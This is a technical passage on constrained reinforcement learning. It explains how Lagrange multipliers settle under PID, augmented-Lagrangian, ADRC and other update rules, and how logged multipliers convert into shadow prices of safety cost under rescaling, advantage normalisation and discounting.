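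Kwon and colleagues tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They set each environment's cap at the largest value up to which the average final return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. The cap was 1 for a grid world, 10 for two other environments and 30 for the remaining two. The step size equals the cap, so for the same relative violation, λ changes thirty times as fast for an agent with a cap of 30 as for one with a cap of 1.

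On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at between 0.25 and 0.46 of the cap. That puts the peak below 0.5 in the grid world and at 7.5 or more in the environments with a cap of 30. Most of this difference comes from the caps, so the multipliers alone are not enough to conclude that the shadow price of safety is at least fifteen times as high in the second group. Single episodes also have a large effect on the multiplier. In Ant, which has a cap of 30, episodes that broke their budget on the test tasks exceeded it by about 12 on average. The update divides the excess by 15, the largest budget in that environment, so one such episode is enough to raise λ from 0 to 24.

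## What PID and other modified updates do to the price

The basic update responds to a violation only by adding it to a running total, which control engineers call integral control. A sudden jump in cost therefore takes many updates to change the penalty much. Stooke and colleagues add two terms that respond immediately, making the rule a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, the type commonly used to hold a temperature or speed at a set level. The extra terms do not change the value at which λ can settle. In a noisy run, however, they split the penalty between several terms, so the logged value depends on which terms the software records.

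### The algorithm line by line

The user chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. The accumulated violation I and the previous cost both start at zero. After measuring the cost J_C, each update does the following:

1. Compute the violation, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Compute the latest rise in cost, ∂ = (J_C − previous J_C)₊, which is zero if the cost fell.
3. Replace I by (I + Δ)₊, so that the total never goes below zero.
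4. Set λ = (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊.
5. Store J_C as the previous cost.

With K_P = K_D = 0, the PID update is the basic update with a dual learning rate of K_I, starting from zero. Otherwise, λ can jump. In the running example (reward 20x − x², cost x, a budget of 4 and λ* = 12), if the agent starts at x = 10 with K_P = 6, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 3, the first update sets λ to 36 + 3 + 30 = 69. The derivative term is 30 only because the algorithm treats the agent's whole initial cost as a rise from zero.

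In some of their robot experiments, Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. Without smoothing, a cost 10 units over budget would add 10 to λ at once through the proportional term and 0.1 per update through the integral term. They smoothed the proportional and derivative terms, which spreads the jump over several updates.

### The resting value

Suppose a run without noise has converged to a positive λ. The integral I is no longer changing, so Δ = 0, and the cost is no longer changing, so ∂ = 0. Only the integral term remains, so λ = K_I I. If the policy is also optimal for this λ, then λ solves the dual problem, because the policy exactly meets the budget. So K_I I = λ*, whatever the gains. If the constraint is slack, I falls to zero, the proportional term is negative, and λ is correctly zero.

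The proportional term matters for how training gets there. For the gradual agent, the multiplier now follows λ̇ = b(x − 4) + K_P ẋ, and the spring equation becomes

ẍ + a(2 + K_P)ẋ + ab(x − 4) = 0

K_P therefore adds friction. With b = 16a, the basic update overshoots and oscillates, and K_P = 6 is just enough to stop the oscillation. In the frictionless example with reward 12x, K_P is the only source of friction, and K_P = 8 is enough.

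For a policy with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds K_P ∇g∇ᵀg to the damping matrix, where g is the violation. This never reduces the damping, but it adds none in directions that leave the cost unchanged. The derivative term multiplies ẍ by 1 + aK_D in the spring equation, so it adds mass rather than friction. Stooke and colleagues introduce it to anticipate violations and warn that it may be prone to instability.

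Too much friction is also a problem, because the run takes longer to settle. When the multiplier is slow, its time constant in the running example is about (2 + K_P)/b, so K_P = 18 makes the run settle ten times more slowly than K_P = 0. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, varied K_P while training an image classifier that could use at most 30% of its connections. Low values made the network sparser than necessary. Raising K_P reduced this overshoot, until the runs ended with networks that were too dense. The resting point was the same for every K_P, so at least some of these runs must have ended before reaching it.

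### The log before the run settles

If the gradual agent starts at x = 10 with K_P = 6 and K_I matched to b = 16a, the λ applied to the policy begins at 36 and the integral term begins at 0. When the cost first meets the budget, at time 0.5/a, the proportional term is zero, so the applied λ and the integral term are both 13.6. This is still too high because the policy is still moving. The cost then dips slightly below the budget, and both values settle at 12.

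In a slower run, the policy has time to adapt to each λ, so the applied λ equals 20 − 2x, the frontier's slope at the agent's current cost x. The integral term is lower by K_P(x − 4). At a cost of 4.5, the applied λ is 11 and the integral term is 8. The correct price at the limit of 4 is 12, so the integral term has four times the error, even though it is smoother and looks more like a settled price.

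### Noise and the derivative term

Measured costs never stop fluctuating, so a real run never rests in the strict sense. Suppose the policy's true cost is steady at the budget and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The violation then averages zero. The rise ∂ does not, because the algorithm discards the falls. The difference between two consecutive measurements has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the positive part of a normal variable with mean zero averages its standard deviation divided by √(2π). So

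average ∂ = √2σ/√(2π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

The derivative term adds 0.56 K_D σ to λ on average throughout training. The policy responds to the whole penalty, so the integral settles lower, which keeps the cost on budget. With σ = 2 and K_D = 3, a slowly adapting agent in the running example still faces an average λ of 12, with 3.4 from the derivative term and 8.6 from the integral. If the derivative term alone exceeds the price, the integral falls close to zero and the agent's average cost drops below the budget.

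Smoothing reduces this bias. OmniSafe's documentation for its multiplier classes, *Lagrange Multiplier*, lists moving averages for the proportional and derivative terms and a delay for the derivative. If the moving average puts 95% of its weight on past values and the derivative compares smoothed costs ten updates apart, the factor of 0.56 falls to about 0.06.

The outer clip in step 4 has a similar but smaller effect. With K_P = 6 and σ = 2, the proportional term has a standard deviation of 12, as large as the price, so λ is often clipped to zero. Clipping raises the average of λ, so the integral settles lower, at about 10.8, even with K_D = 0. Individual logged values of λ have a standard deviation of about 10.

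### Which value estimates λ*

A single applied value is a poor estimate when K_P or K_D is large, but an average over a settled stretch is much better. If λ and I stay above zero, the proportional term adds only K_P times the change in I, divided by N, to the average over N updates, which is nearly zero. That leaves the integral and the derivative's steady contribution, which together are the penalty that holds the policy at its budget.

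This average equals λ* only if the policy changes slowly enough to respond to the average penalty and the frontier is close to straight, or has constant curvature, over the costs the agent visits. The integral alone is a good estimate under narrower conditions: K_D is zero or the noise is small, λ rarely hits zero, and the average cost equals the budget.

Stooke and colleagues' code divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates from becoming too large. This does not change the best policy at a fixed λ, but it gives less weight to updates made when λ is high. If λ alternates between 6 and 18, the average is 12, but plain gradient steps bring the policy to rest where the slope of the frontier is about 9.2. In general, one plus the price equals the harmonic mean of 1 + λ. The average therefore overstates the price, and the error grows with the size of the swings.

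When a constraint is slack, the average applied multiplier can be a worse estimate of the price than the integral term. For example, if a fixed policy averages 2 units under budget, with a noise standard deviation of 20 and K_P = 1, the proportional term clipped at zero averages about 7 by itself, although the true price is zero. As with the basic update, an average cost below the budget is a sign of this problem.

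OmniSafe's documentation gives a PID formula that adds the three terms to the previous λ, while Stooke and colleagues set λ equal to their sum. If a program followed OmniSafe's formula literally, λ would settle only when the accumulated violation was zero, and an engineer who read the price from the integral would get 0 instead of 12. The formula contains a learning rate that the class does not list among its parameters, so the source code may well work differently and is a safer guide than the formula.

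### PI control and the augmented Lagrangian

Without the derivative term and the clips, the change in λ from one update to the next is

K_I Δ_k + K_P(Δ_k − Δ_{k−1})

Sohrabi and colleagues point out that this is a generalised form of optimistic gradient ascent. When K_P = K_I, the multiplier changes by K_I times the difference between twice the current violation and the previous one. ReLOAD applies the same correction to both the policy and the multiplier. PI control corrects only the multiplier, which Moskovitz and colleagues found insufficient on some problems. The size of K_P may explain why PI control can still work. In the 12x example with simultaneous steps of 0.05 and 0.8, the squared size of the swings grew by 4% per update. It still grows by about 0.2% with K_P = K_I = 0.8, but shrinks by about 4% with K_P = 1.6.

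Ordinary momentum makes things worse because, by the same algebra, it reduces damping. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum with coefficient β amounts to a smoothed PI rule with a negative proportional gain, −K_I β/(1 − β), which is −9K_I at the common setting β = 0.9.

They tested this by training a support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem has known optimal multipliers, to separate two classes of iris flowers. They tuned each method to bring its multipliers as close as possible to the optimum after 5,000 steps. Only their PI rule converged to the right values, and only with a K_P of at least 1. Gradient ascent, momentum, Adam and a rule that resets a multiplier to zero whenever its constraint has some slack all failed. Every method that did not diverge still classified all the flowers correctly, so perfect classification was not evidence that the multipliers were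 correct.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, connect PI control to the quadratic penalty described earlier. The augmented method stores a multiplier μ and adds a penalty of (c/2)Δ² while the constraint is active. Differentiating the penalty shows that the policy responds as if the multiplier were

(μ + cΔ)₊

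If μ grows by η_λΔ at each update, then μ behaves like the integral term K_I I, and μ + cΔ behaves like the applied λ of a PI controller with K_P = c. For equality constraints, where the cost must equal the budget, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of policies if their starting values match. For inequality constraints, the methods clip at different places, so their sequences differ, but they have the same stable resting points if every binding constraint has a positive multiplier.

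In an augmented method, μ + cΔ is therefore a better price estimate than the stored μ. Suppose μ = 6 and c = 4 in the running example, and the agent fully optimises its objective. It picks x = 5, so μ + cΔ = 6 + 4 × 1 = 10, which is the slope of the frontier at a cost of 5. If the method then stores 10, the agent picks x = 4.33 and the estimate becomes 11.33. Each round reduces the error by a factor of three.

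For slack constraints the difference can last much longer. Once the cost is more than μ/c below the budget, μ + cΔ is negative and the policy receives no penalty. But in the version that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien analyse, the stored multiplier shrinks by only a fraction η_λ/c per update. If that fraction is 0.001, μ takes almost 700 updates to halve, and a log of μ would show a price for a constraint that no longer affects the policy.

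### Prices that the dual problem misses

The extra friction also makes more points stable, and at some of them the resting multiplier is a better shadow price than λ*. Suppose an agent must choose a single x between 0 and 10, without randomising, and earns x² at cost x. At a budget of 4 it can earn 16, and the shadow price is 8. The frontier is not concave, because it gets steeper as the budget grows. Its concave hull is the line 10x, which gives λ* = 10 and a duality gap of 24.

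The basic update cannot settle here, because the curvature now acts as negative friction:

ẍ + a(K_P − 2)ẋ + ab(x − 4) = 0

With K_P above 2 the friction is positive, and a run that starts near x = 4 settles there with λ = 8, the true slope. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove more generally that, with a large enough K_P and small enough learning rates, every strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions becomes a stable resting point, and nothing else does. The restriction to local solutions matters in a neural network because the multiplier gives the marginal loss only among policies close to the current one, and a very different policy might satisfy a tighter budget with a smaller loss.

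The proof also requires one policy step per multiplier update. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm does not meet this condition because it builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explain that the equivalence holds only for the first of these steps, after which the policy optimises the ordinary Lagrangian with λ frozen. In the x² example, a frozen λ of 8 pushes the agent further from x = 4 after any slight deviation. For training with several policy steps per multiplier update, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

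These forms can also respond differently to noise. Suppose λ = 12, K_P = 6, K_I is tiny, and one batch has zero cost, which is 4 below the budget. In Stooke and colleagues' form, λ drops to 0 and returns to about 12 on the next normal batch. In the recursive form, with λ clipped after every change, it drops to 0 and then rises by 6 × 4 to 24. If this happens repeatedly, λ increases until the agent's average cost is below the budget.

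### ADRC and the moving budget

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a technique called active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC. It combines everything unknown about a system into one "disturbance", estimates the disturbance from measurements and cancels it. They treat the cost as a moving object whose acceleration is f − λ, where f contains every other influence, including the agent's pursuit of reward. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its final rule follows only if λ lowers the cost.) After substituting the estimate of f, the rule becomes

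λ = K_P(J_C − r) + K_D(J̇_C − ṙ) + K_I ∫(J_C − r) − r̈

Here r is a reference cost that starts at the agent's initial cost and moves smoothly to d. The three gains are the coefficients of (s + ω)(s² + k_d s + k_p), where ω sets how fast the disturbance estimate adapts. Every cubic factors this way, so any PID gains correspond to some ADRC settings. The disturbance estimate therefore adds no separate term to the multiplier. The rule differs from PID in its moving reference and its method for choosing the gains.

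Once r has reached d and the run has settled, only the integral term remains, so the multiplier again rests at λ*. In the paper's model, the cost has then stopped accelerating, so f = λ. Subtracting the estimated disturbance to "clean" the multiplier would therefore leave zero, because at rest the estimate equals the price. Unlike Stooke and colleagues' rule, this derivative term counts decreases in cost as well as increases, so its noise averages out unless λ hits zero.

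The moving reference r matters when a run stops early. Suppose the agent in the running example starts at a steady cost of 10 and follows r closely. When r has fallen to 6.4, λ is about 7.2, which is the correct price for a budget of 6.4 rather than d. The accumulated term also measures cost above r instead of d, so it doesn't record the total excess over d. A log from this method needs to include r alongside λ.

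### A surrogate for the dual problem

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the dual objective. For a batch of episodes with returns R and costs C, it chooses the λ between zero and a cap that minimises

τ log E[e^{(R − λC)/τ}] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

where c is the average cost. The first term is a soft version of the maximum of R − λC. The second subtracts the current cost once more, and the last keeps λ from jumping. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for a λ between the limits:

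c + m(λ) = d + λ/β

Here m(λ) is a weighted average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high R − λC. The rule therefore compares the budget with roughly twice the agent's cost, so it starts to penalise the agent when its cost reaches about half the budget. This is deliberate, because the method is meant to act before a violation.

The resting value depends on β. If every episode of the running example has the same cost, m = c = x, and the condition becomes 2x = 4 + λ/β. Combining it with the agent's response, x = 10 − λ/2, and ignoring the cap gives:

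| β | λ at rest | Cost at rest (budget 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 2.7 |

Only β = 3 gives the correct multiplier for budget d. The paper proves that its rule recovers the optimal multiplier when β = λ*/m(λ*), which is 12/4 here, but setting β this way requires already knowing λ*. The theorem also assumes an entropy bonus in the objective, so even with this β, λ* is the marginal loss in reward plus the entropy bonus. Still, each λ in the table is the correct slope at the cost beside it, so a settled and fully optimised run gives a shadow price, though usually for a budget other than d.

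The paper's experiments use β = 0.1 and τ = 1. With τ = 1, an episode whose penalised return is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so m can depend almost entirely on the cost of the episode with the highest penalised return in the batch. On one first-person visual task, the agent's average cost was 12.8 with a budget of 50. Under the basic update, a steady positive λ with cost this far below budget would suggest noise or an unfinished run, but this rule can produce one by design. On a simulated four-legged robot, raising β from 0.1 to infinity made the average change in λ per update about nine times as large. The multiplier trajectories were therefore very different, but the policies were similar, with final rewards between 3,086 and 3,200 and every average cost within budget.

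### A multiplier for every state

A multiplier network outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s, and each state has its own safety requirement. Suppose every starting state has the same budget d, and the Lagrangian averages λ(s) times each state's violation over the starting distribution. If all the budgets tighten by the same amount, the marginal loss of reward is the average of λ(s) over that distribution, under the same conditions as for a single multiplier.

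That average is still not the price of one overall budget. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states, with reward 20x − x² in the first and 10x − x²/2 in the second, where x is the cost. If each state has a budget of 4, the multipliers are 12 and 6, and tightening both budgets reduces average reward by about 9 per unit of budget. If only the average cost is limited to 4, the agent uses 6 in the first state and 2 in the second, where both slopes are 8. The price is then 8, and the average reward rises from 48 to 51 because the agent can use more of the budget in the state where it adds more reward. The two problems would have the same multiplier if λ(s) were the same in every state.

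Zhang and colleagues (2026) train their multiplier network by regression towards max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0), where ρ is the penalty coefficient and F(s) measures the violation from state s. This is the same estimate, multiplier plus penalty times violation, applied state by state. Assuming convexity and exact function approximation, they prove that the multipliers converge weakly. This means that averages over a fixed, well-behaved distribution of states converge, but the value at any particular state may not.

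In the paper's practical algorithm, F(s) is the expected discounted number of future unsafe steps, and the requirement is F(s) ≤ 0. As with the warehouse robot's budget of zero, the exact update never lowers the multiplier, and the valid multipliers have no upper limit. The learned multipliers may rank states by danger, which is one of the paper's aims, but their size does not reliably measure the marginal loss of reward.

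The table below assumes a positive price, a policy that is optimal for the penalty it faces, and no binding cap.

| Rule | Value at rest | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Basic update | λ* | Average λ over whole cycles |
| PI control | Integral term = λ* without noise | Average applied λ, with the average cost |
| PID with clipped derivative | Integral term + average derivative term = λ*, if λ rarely hits zero | Average applied λ; the integral alone is too low |
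| Augmented Lagrangian | Stored multiplier = λ* on a concave frontier | (μ + cΔ)₊, as the price at the cost reached |
| ADRC | λ*, once the reference has reached d | Average applied λ, with the reference cost |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | β(c + m − d), which equals λ* only for one value of β | λ as the price at the cost reached, including any entropy bonus |
| Multiplier network | A function of state, not unique when the budget is zero | Average over starting states, as the price of tightening all their budgets together |

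## Converting the logged multiplier into reward per unit of cost

A multiplier can converge correctly and still be in the wrong units. Reading λ as a price assumes that the policy maximises J_R − λJ_C, with reward and cost each on the scale used in the log. Many programs rescale one or both before the policy update, usually so that the same settings work on different tasks. In the running example (reward 20x − x², cost x, a budget of 4), the true price is 12, but the logged multiplier could be 4, 1 or 120, depending on the code.

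### The weights in the policy update

Whatever the code does, each policy update moves the parameters in a direction of the form

w_R ∇J_R − w_C ∇J_C

where the gradients are those of the original reward and cost, and w_R and w_C collect all the rescaling. When the run settles, the two terms cancel. At the best policy for a budget, ∇J_R also equals the price times ∇J_C, because otherwise a small change in the parameters could raise the reward without raising the cost. Hence

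price = w_C / w_R

The table applies this to common kinds of rescaling. An advantage is an estimate of how much more reward or cost an action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Policy updates use advantages to estimate the gradients, so dividing the advantages by a number divides the estimated gradients by the same number.

| What the code does | w_R | w_C | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
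| Divides the whole objective by 1 + λ | 1/(1 + λ) | λ/(1 + λ) | λ |
| Multiplies rewards by k | k | λ | λ/k |
| Multiplies costs by m | 1 | λm | λm |
| Divides reward advantages by their standard deviation σ_r | 1/σ_r | λ | λσ_r |
| Divides reward and cost advantages by σ_r and σ_c | 1/σ_r | λ/σ_c | λσ_r/σ_c |
| Combines the advantages, then divides by their joint standard deviation σ | 1/σ | λ/σ | λ |
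| Multiplies the cost gradient by β and divides by 1 + λ | 1/(1 + λ) | λβ/(1 + λ) | λβ |

The table omits the multiplier's own update. Dividing every violation by ten before updating λ slows λ down, as a lower learning rate would, but does not change the value it settles at.

If the weights fluctuate and the policy takes plain gradient steps, the safest estimate is the ratio of the average w_C to the average w_R. Under the first rule, this gives the harmonic-mean correction described earlier.

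Dividing by 1 + λ is very common. OmniSafe's source code for PPO-Lag, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, does this but logs λ itself, so the logged value needs no conversion to account for the division. The documentation of SafePO, another library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same formula. Some of Stooke and colleagues' graphs show u = λ/(1 + λ) instead, so the price is u/(1 − u). The price is hard to read off a graph when u is close to 1, since 0.92 means a price of 11.5 and 0.93 means 13.3.

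Fixed scale factors are easy to undo but easy to miss. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings. If it applies to the costs in the policy update, a multiplier of 12 means a price of 1.2 per original unit of cost. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, multiplies rewards by 0.1 and normalises advantages, but reports undiscounted sums of reward and cost per episode. The conversion depends on the order of operations. If the code combines the advantages and then normalises them, the price in reported reward is 10λ. If it normalises only the reward advantages, σ_r has shrunk tenfold along with the rewards, so the price is λ times the standard deviation they would have had without the scaling.

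### Standardised advantages

OmniSafe's buffer, which stores experience for the next update, subtracts the mean from the reward advantages and from the cost advantages, each using its own mean, but divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation, σ_r. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, because a policy can't raise the probability of every action at once. Dividing by σ_r does change it, so the logged multiplier λ corresponds to λσ_r units of reward per unit of cost.

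The comments in the same file are misleading on this point. They describe subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then describe the program as applying "the same trick" to the cost. A reader who trusted them would use λσ_r/σ_c, which would double the shadow price when σ_c = 0.5.

Two settings, `standardized_rew_adv` and `standardized_cost_adv`, turn these steps on. Both are off by default in OmniSafe's basic buffer class, but PPO-Lag normally takes its settings from a preset file that can override those defaults. The conversion therefore depends on the configuration saved with the run.

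Suppose σ_r is 3 in the running example. The policy update then balances at λ = 4, because 4 × 3 = 12. If the program also divided all rewards by 5 before computing advantages, σ_r would be 0.6. The multiplier would still settle at 4, and the conversion would be 4 × 0.6 × 5 = 12.

The same invariance makes multipliers from different tasks hard to compare. Doubling the reward doubles both the true shadow price and σ_r, so λ stays at 4. Two tasks with equal multipliers can therefore have very different shadow prices, even if both measure reward in the same units.

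The conversion factor also changes during a run. σ_r measures how much the advantages vary within a batch, and part of that variation is estimation error. σ_r can fall as the critic's predictions improve or as the policy becomes less random. If it falls from 3 to 1.5, λ must rise from 4 to 8 to keep the agent at the same budget, although the shadow price is still 12. An engineer who saw only λ would conclude that the price had doubled. With plain gradient steps and a dual learning rate of 0.01, λ rises that far only after the agent has exceeded its cost budget by a total of 400 units.

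Converting a log requires σ_r from every update as well as λ. OmniSafe's buffer calculates σ_r but does not return it with the data, so users have to add a line of code to record it. Each update's σ_r can then be paired with the λ logged for that update. The buffer uses one σ_r for the whole batch, and PPO-Lag changes λ before it trains the policy, so the logged λ is the one the policy has just trained on.

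The buffer has another setting that affects the price. It can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, penalty_coef times the cost, before computing advantages. The price is then

penalty_coef + λσ_r

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the penalised advantages. With the fixed penalty of 5 from the earlier example and σ_r = 3, λ settles at 2.33 instead of 4. The default is zero.

### One denominator or several

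*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examines whether to normalise reward and cost before or after combining them. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at the same task and measures how many standard deviations each attempt's reward is above the group's mean. If the program adds the reward and penalties before normalising, it divides every term by the standard deviation of the total. Raising one multiplier increases that standard deviation and so changes how much the other terms contribute to the update.

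The paper's remedy is to standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This made the multipliers more stable in its experiments but makes them harder to interpret, because dividing by separate standard deviations leaves a factor of σ_r/σ_c in the shadow price. A shared denominator would cancel out, although groups with little variation would still get more weight.

This factor can reverse a comparison between budgets. In the paper, an attempt's cost is 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of attempts break the rule, the cost's standard deviation σ_c is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at a rate of 10% and 0.14 at 2%. Suppose tightening the budget from 10% to 2% doubles the price and the rewards vary as much as before. If the standard deviations are about the same in every group, the multiplier falls by about 7%, because σ_c has more than halved.

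### A multiplier that settles at 1

Stooke and colleagues propose a rescaling that removes the price from λ almost entirely. They multiply the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

the ratio of the lengths of the two gradients. At λ = 1, reward and cost then contribute equally to the policy update. The intention is to give λ the same meaning on every task, so that one set of controller gains works for all of them. They note that this encourages λ* = 1.

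The conversion is price = λβ. Suppose the run reaches an exact optimum where the budget binds and no parameter is at a limit of its range.

1. At such an optimum, ∇J_R = price × ∇J_C, so the gradients are parallel.
2. The ratio of their lengths is therefore the price, so β = price.
3. Since price = λβ, λ = 1.

This holds at every budget. In the running example, the reward gradient is 20 − 2x and the cost gradient is 1. At a budget of 4, β is 12 and λ is 1. At a budget of 8, β is 4 and λ is still 1. An engineer who compared only the logged multipliers would conclude that both budgets had the same price, but the price at a budget of 4 is three times the price at 8, and the difference appears only in β.

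With the basic multiplier update, this rescaling can also bring back oscillation. The agent's gradient step in the running example becomes proportional to

(20 − 2x)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1 the agent stays wherever it is, even if that is far from the budget. The curvature of the reward no longer damps its movement, so small oscillations around x = 4 and λ = 1 persist. The proportional term of a PID update restores the damping. In a policy with many parameters, the reward and cost gradients are usually not parallel away from the optimum, so some damping may remain.

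### What noise does to the ratio

A training program estimates both gradients from a limited batch, and the noise makes both estimates longer on average. If independent noise of typical length n_R affects the reward gradient and noise of length n_C affects the cost gradient, the measured ratio is roughly

β ≈ √(‖∇J_R‖² + n_R²) / √(‖∇J_C‖² + n_C²)

With noise, the measured β no longer equals the price, so λ need not settle at 1. At a budget of 4, for example, the true reward and cost gradients are 12 and 1. If the noise is n_R = 6 and n_C = 2, the measured β is 6 and λ settles at 2. At a budget of 8, the true gradients are 4 and 1, and the same noise gives a β of about 3.2 and a λ of about 1.24.

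The multiplier now changes with the budget, but it falls by only 38% while the price falls by two thirds. If the noise is much larger than both gradients, β is close to n_R/n_C and barely depends on the budget. The multiplier is then roughly proportional to the price, and the proportionality factor depends on the batch size only if the two noises shrink at different rates as the batch grows.

The product λβ is correct in all these cases, as long as β is the value the program used and does not fluctuate much. Stooke and colleagues smooth β with a moving average that puts 90% of the weight on its previous value. This reduces the fluctuations but not the bias, because noise lengthens the gradients in nearly every batch.

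Stooke and colleagues also tried a version of β based on behaviour instead of parameters. It compares how far the policy would move in an update for reward alone with how far it would move in an update for cost alone, measured by the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after. For small, plain gradient steps, this divergence grows with the square of the step, so at an exact optimum β is the price squared and λ settles at one over the price. In the running example, the logged λ would be 0.083 at a budget of 4 and 0.25 at a budget of 8, so a higher multiplier would mean a lower price. Optimisers that adjust their own step sizes would give different values. Stooke and colleagues found that this version worked, but that it equalised training across reward scales less well than the ratio of gradient lengths.

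### The reward-scaling experiment

The gradient-length version was tested on PointGoal1, a navigation task with a simple robot and a cost limit of 25. All rewards were multiplied by a factor ρ of 0.1, 1 or 10, which also multiplies λ* by ρ. Training used PI control with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1 for every ρ.

Without β, the learning curves differed greatly. The three multipliers were almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, roughly as the theory predicts. The multiplier for ρ = 10, from the unfinished run mentioned earlier, was too low because it had to rise ten times as far as the multiplier for ρ = 1 with the same gains. Dividing it by 10 would therefore underestimate the shadow price in the original reward units, even though the conversion is correct.

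Further runs with only the integral term support this explanation. When Stooke and colleagues scaled K_I in proportion to the rewards, using 0.1 for ρ = 10, 0.01 for ρ = 1 and 0.001 for ρ = 0.1, the learning dynamics were the same at all three scales. The same pattern appeared on the harder DoggoGoal2 task.

With β, all three values of ρ gave nearly identical costs, multipliers and returns, after allowing for the scale of the returns. This helps anyone choosing controller gains, but it also means that true prices differing by a factor of 100 produced nearly the same logged multiplier.

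### Discounted advantages and an undiscounted budget

The discount factor can also cause rescaling. OmniSafe, SafePO, and Stooke and colleagues all update λ from the undiscounted total cost of an episode, but the policy update uses discounted advantages, often with γ = 0.99. λ is therefore adjusted to meet a limit on undiscounted cost, but it weights discounted cost in the policy update.

The two totals can differ a lot. If cost arrives evenly over an episode of H steps, discounting from the start keeps a fraction

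κ = (1 − γ^H) / ((1 − γ)H)

of it. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000 this is almost exactly 0.1, so a budget of 25 contacts corresponds to a discounted budget of 2.5. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, use this fraction to convert an episode budget into the units of their cost critic, and describe it as a scale calibration rather than an unbiased estimate.

It would be wrong to multiply every logged λ by 0.1, because discounting shrinks the reward as well. Suppose loosening the budget slightly adds ΔC to total cost and ΔR to total reward, and discounting keeps a fraction κ_C of the first and κ_R of the second. A policy that maximises discounted reward minus λ times discounted cost settles where κ_R ΔR = λκ_C ΔC. Hence

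price = ΔR/ΔC = λκ_C/κ_R

The fractions cancel only when the extra reward and the extra cost have the same timing, and λ is then the price in undiscounted units. The table shows the multiplier that corresponds to a true price of 12 when the extra reward is spread evenly over 1,000 steps.

| When the extra cost arrives | Fraction of cost kept | λ at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the episode | 0.1 | 12 |
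| In the first 100 steps | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| In steps 101 to 200 | 0.23 | 5.2 |
| In the last 100 steps | 0.00007 | 16,000 |

Actual programs rarely produce anything as extreme as the last row. OmniSafe discounts the effects of each action from the time of that action, and gives the advantage at step 900 as much weight as the one at step 1. In such a program, κ_R and κ_C become γ raised to the typical delay between an action and its effect on reward or cost, respectively.

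A robot that drives through a hazard to reach its goal 100 steps later incurs the cost at once, while discounting reduces the reward to 37% of its value. If the true price is 12, λ then settles at about 4.4. If the reward comes at once and the damage 100 steps later, λ settles at about 33. In Safety Gym, hazards often lie on the way to the goal and the largest reward comes on arrival, so its multipliers may tend to be too low. When delays vary between situations, no single conversion factor is exact, and the trained policy may also fall short of the best undiscounted trade-off.

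Different discount factors for reward and cost prevent the cancellation even when the timing is the same. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safety shields for reinforcement learning, lists values of 0.95 and 0.99 for reward and 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 for cost in its settings for comparison methods, including PPO-Lag. With 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for cost, an effect that continues evenly through a long episode counts for about 100 steps of reward but only 10 steps of cost. The multiplier then settles at ten times the price, or 120 in place of 12. For effects that arrive immediately, the two discount factors make no difference. (The same settings include a λ of 0.95, but this is a parameter for estimating advantages and has nothing to do with the multiplier.)

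OmniSafe's documentation also lists a separate discount factor for cost, cost_gamma, but the buffer code uses one discount factor for both reward and cost advantages. Changing cost_gamma would therefore not change the conversion in OmniSafe.

A correct shadow price can also have two different values, depending on whether the return is discounted. Li and colleagues use discounted reward with an undiscounted cost budget. If effects are spread evenly over 1,000 steps and the multiplier applied to the policy is 12, one more unit of cost per episode adds 12 to the undiscounted return but 1.2 to the discounted return in their objective.

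Their method also uses an augmented Lagrangian, so the policy responds to the multiplier plus a penalty term, here (λ + ρ(Q_c − h))₊. Q_c is the critic's prediction of discounted future cost, h is the converted budget and ρ is now the strength of the quadratic penalty, set to 0.1. Completed episodes, not the critic, determine λ. If those episodes meet the budget exactly but the critic's predictions are 2 units above h, the policy faces a penalty of λ + 0.2, and the logged λ is 0.2 below the price in the critic's units. On Walker2d, where they cap λ at 16.5, this gap would hardly matter unless the price is very low. On CarGoal the cap is 0.5, so a gap of 0.2 could be a large part of the price.

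## How an imperfectly optimised policy distorts the price

Even in the right units, a multiplier equals the slope of the frontier only if the policy is the best one for that multiplier. Deep reinforcement learning rarely finds that policy, because it trains a network for a limited time on noisy estimates. The resulting policy may fall slightly or far short of the best one, and in either case the run can still settle with a steady λ and a cost that meets the budget.

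### A small loss of reward allows a large error in the price

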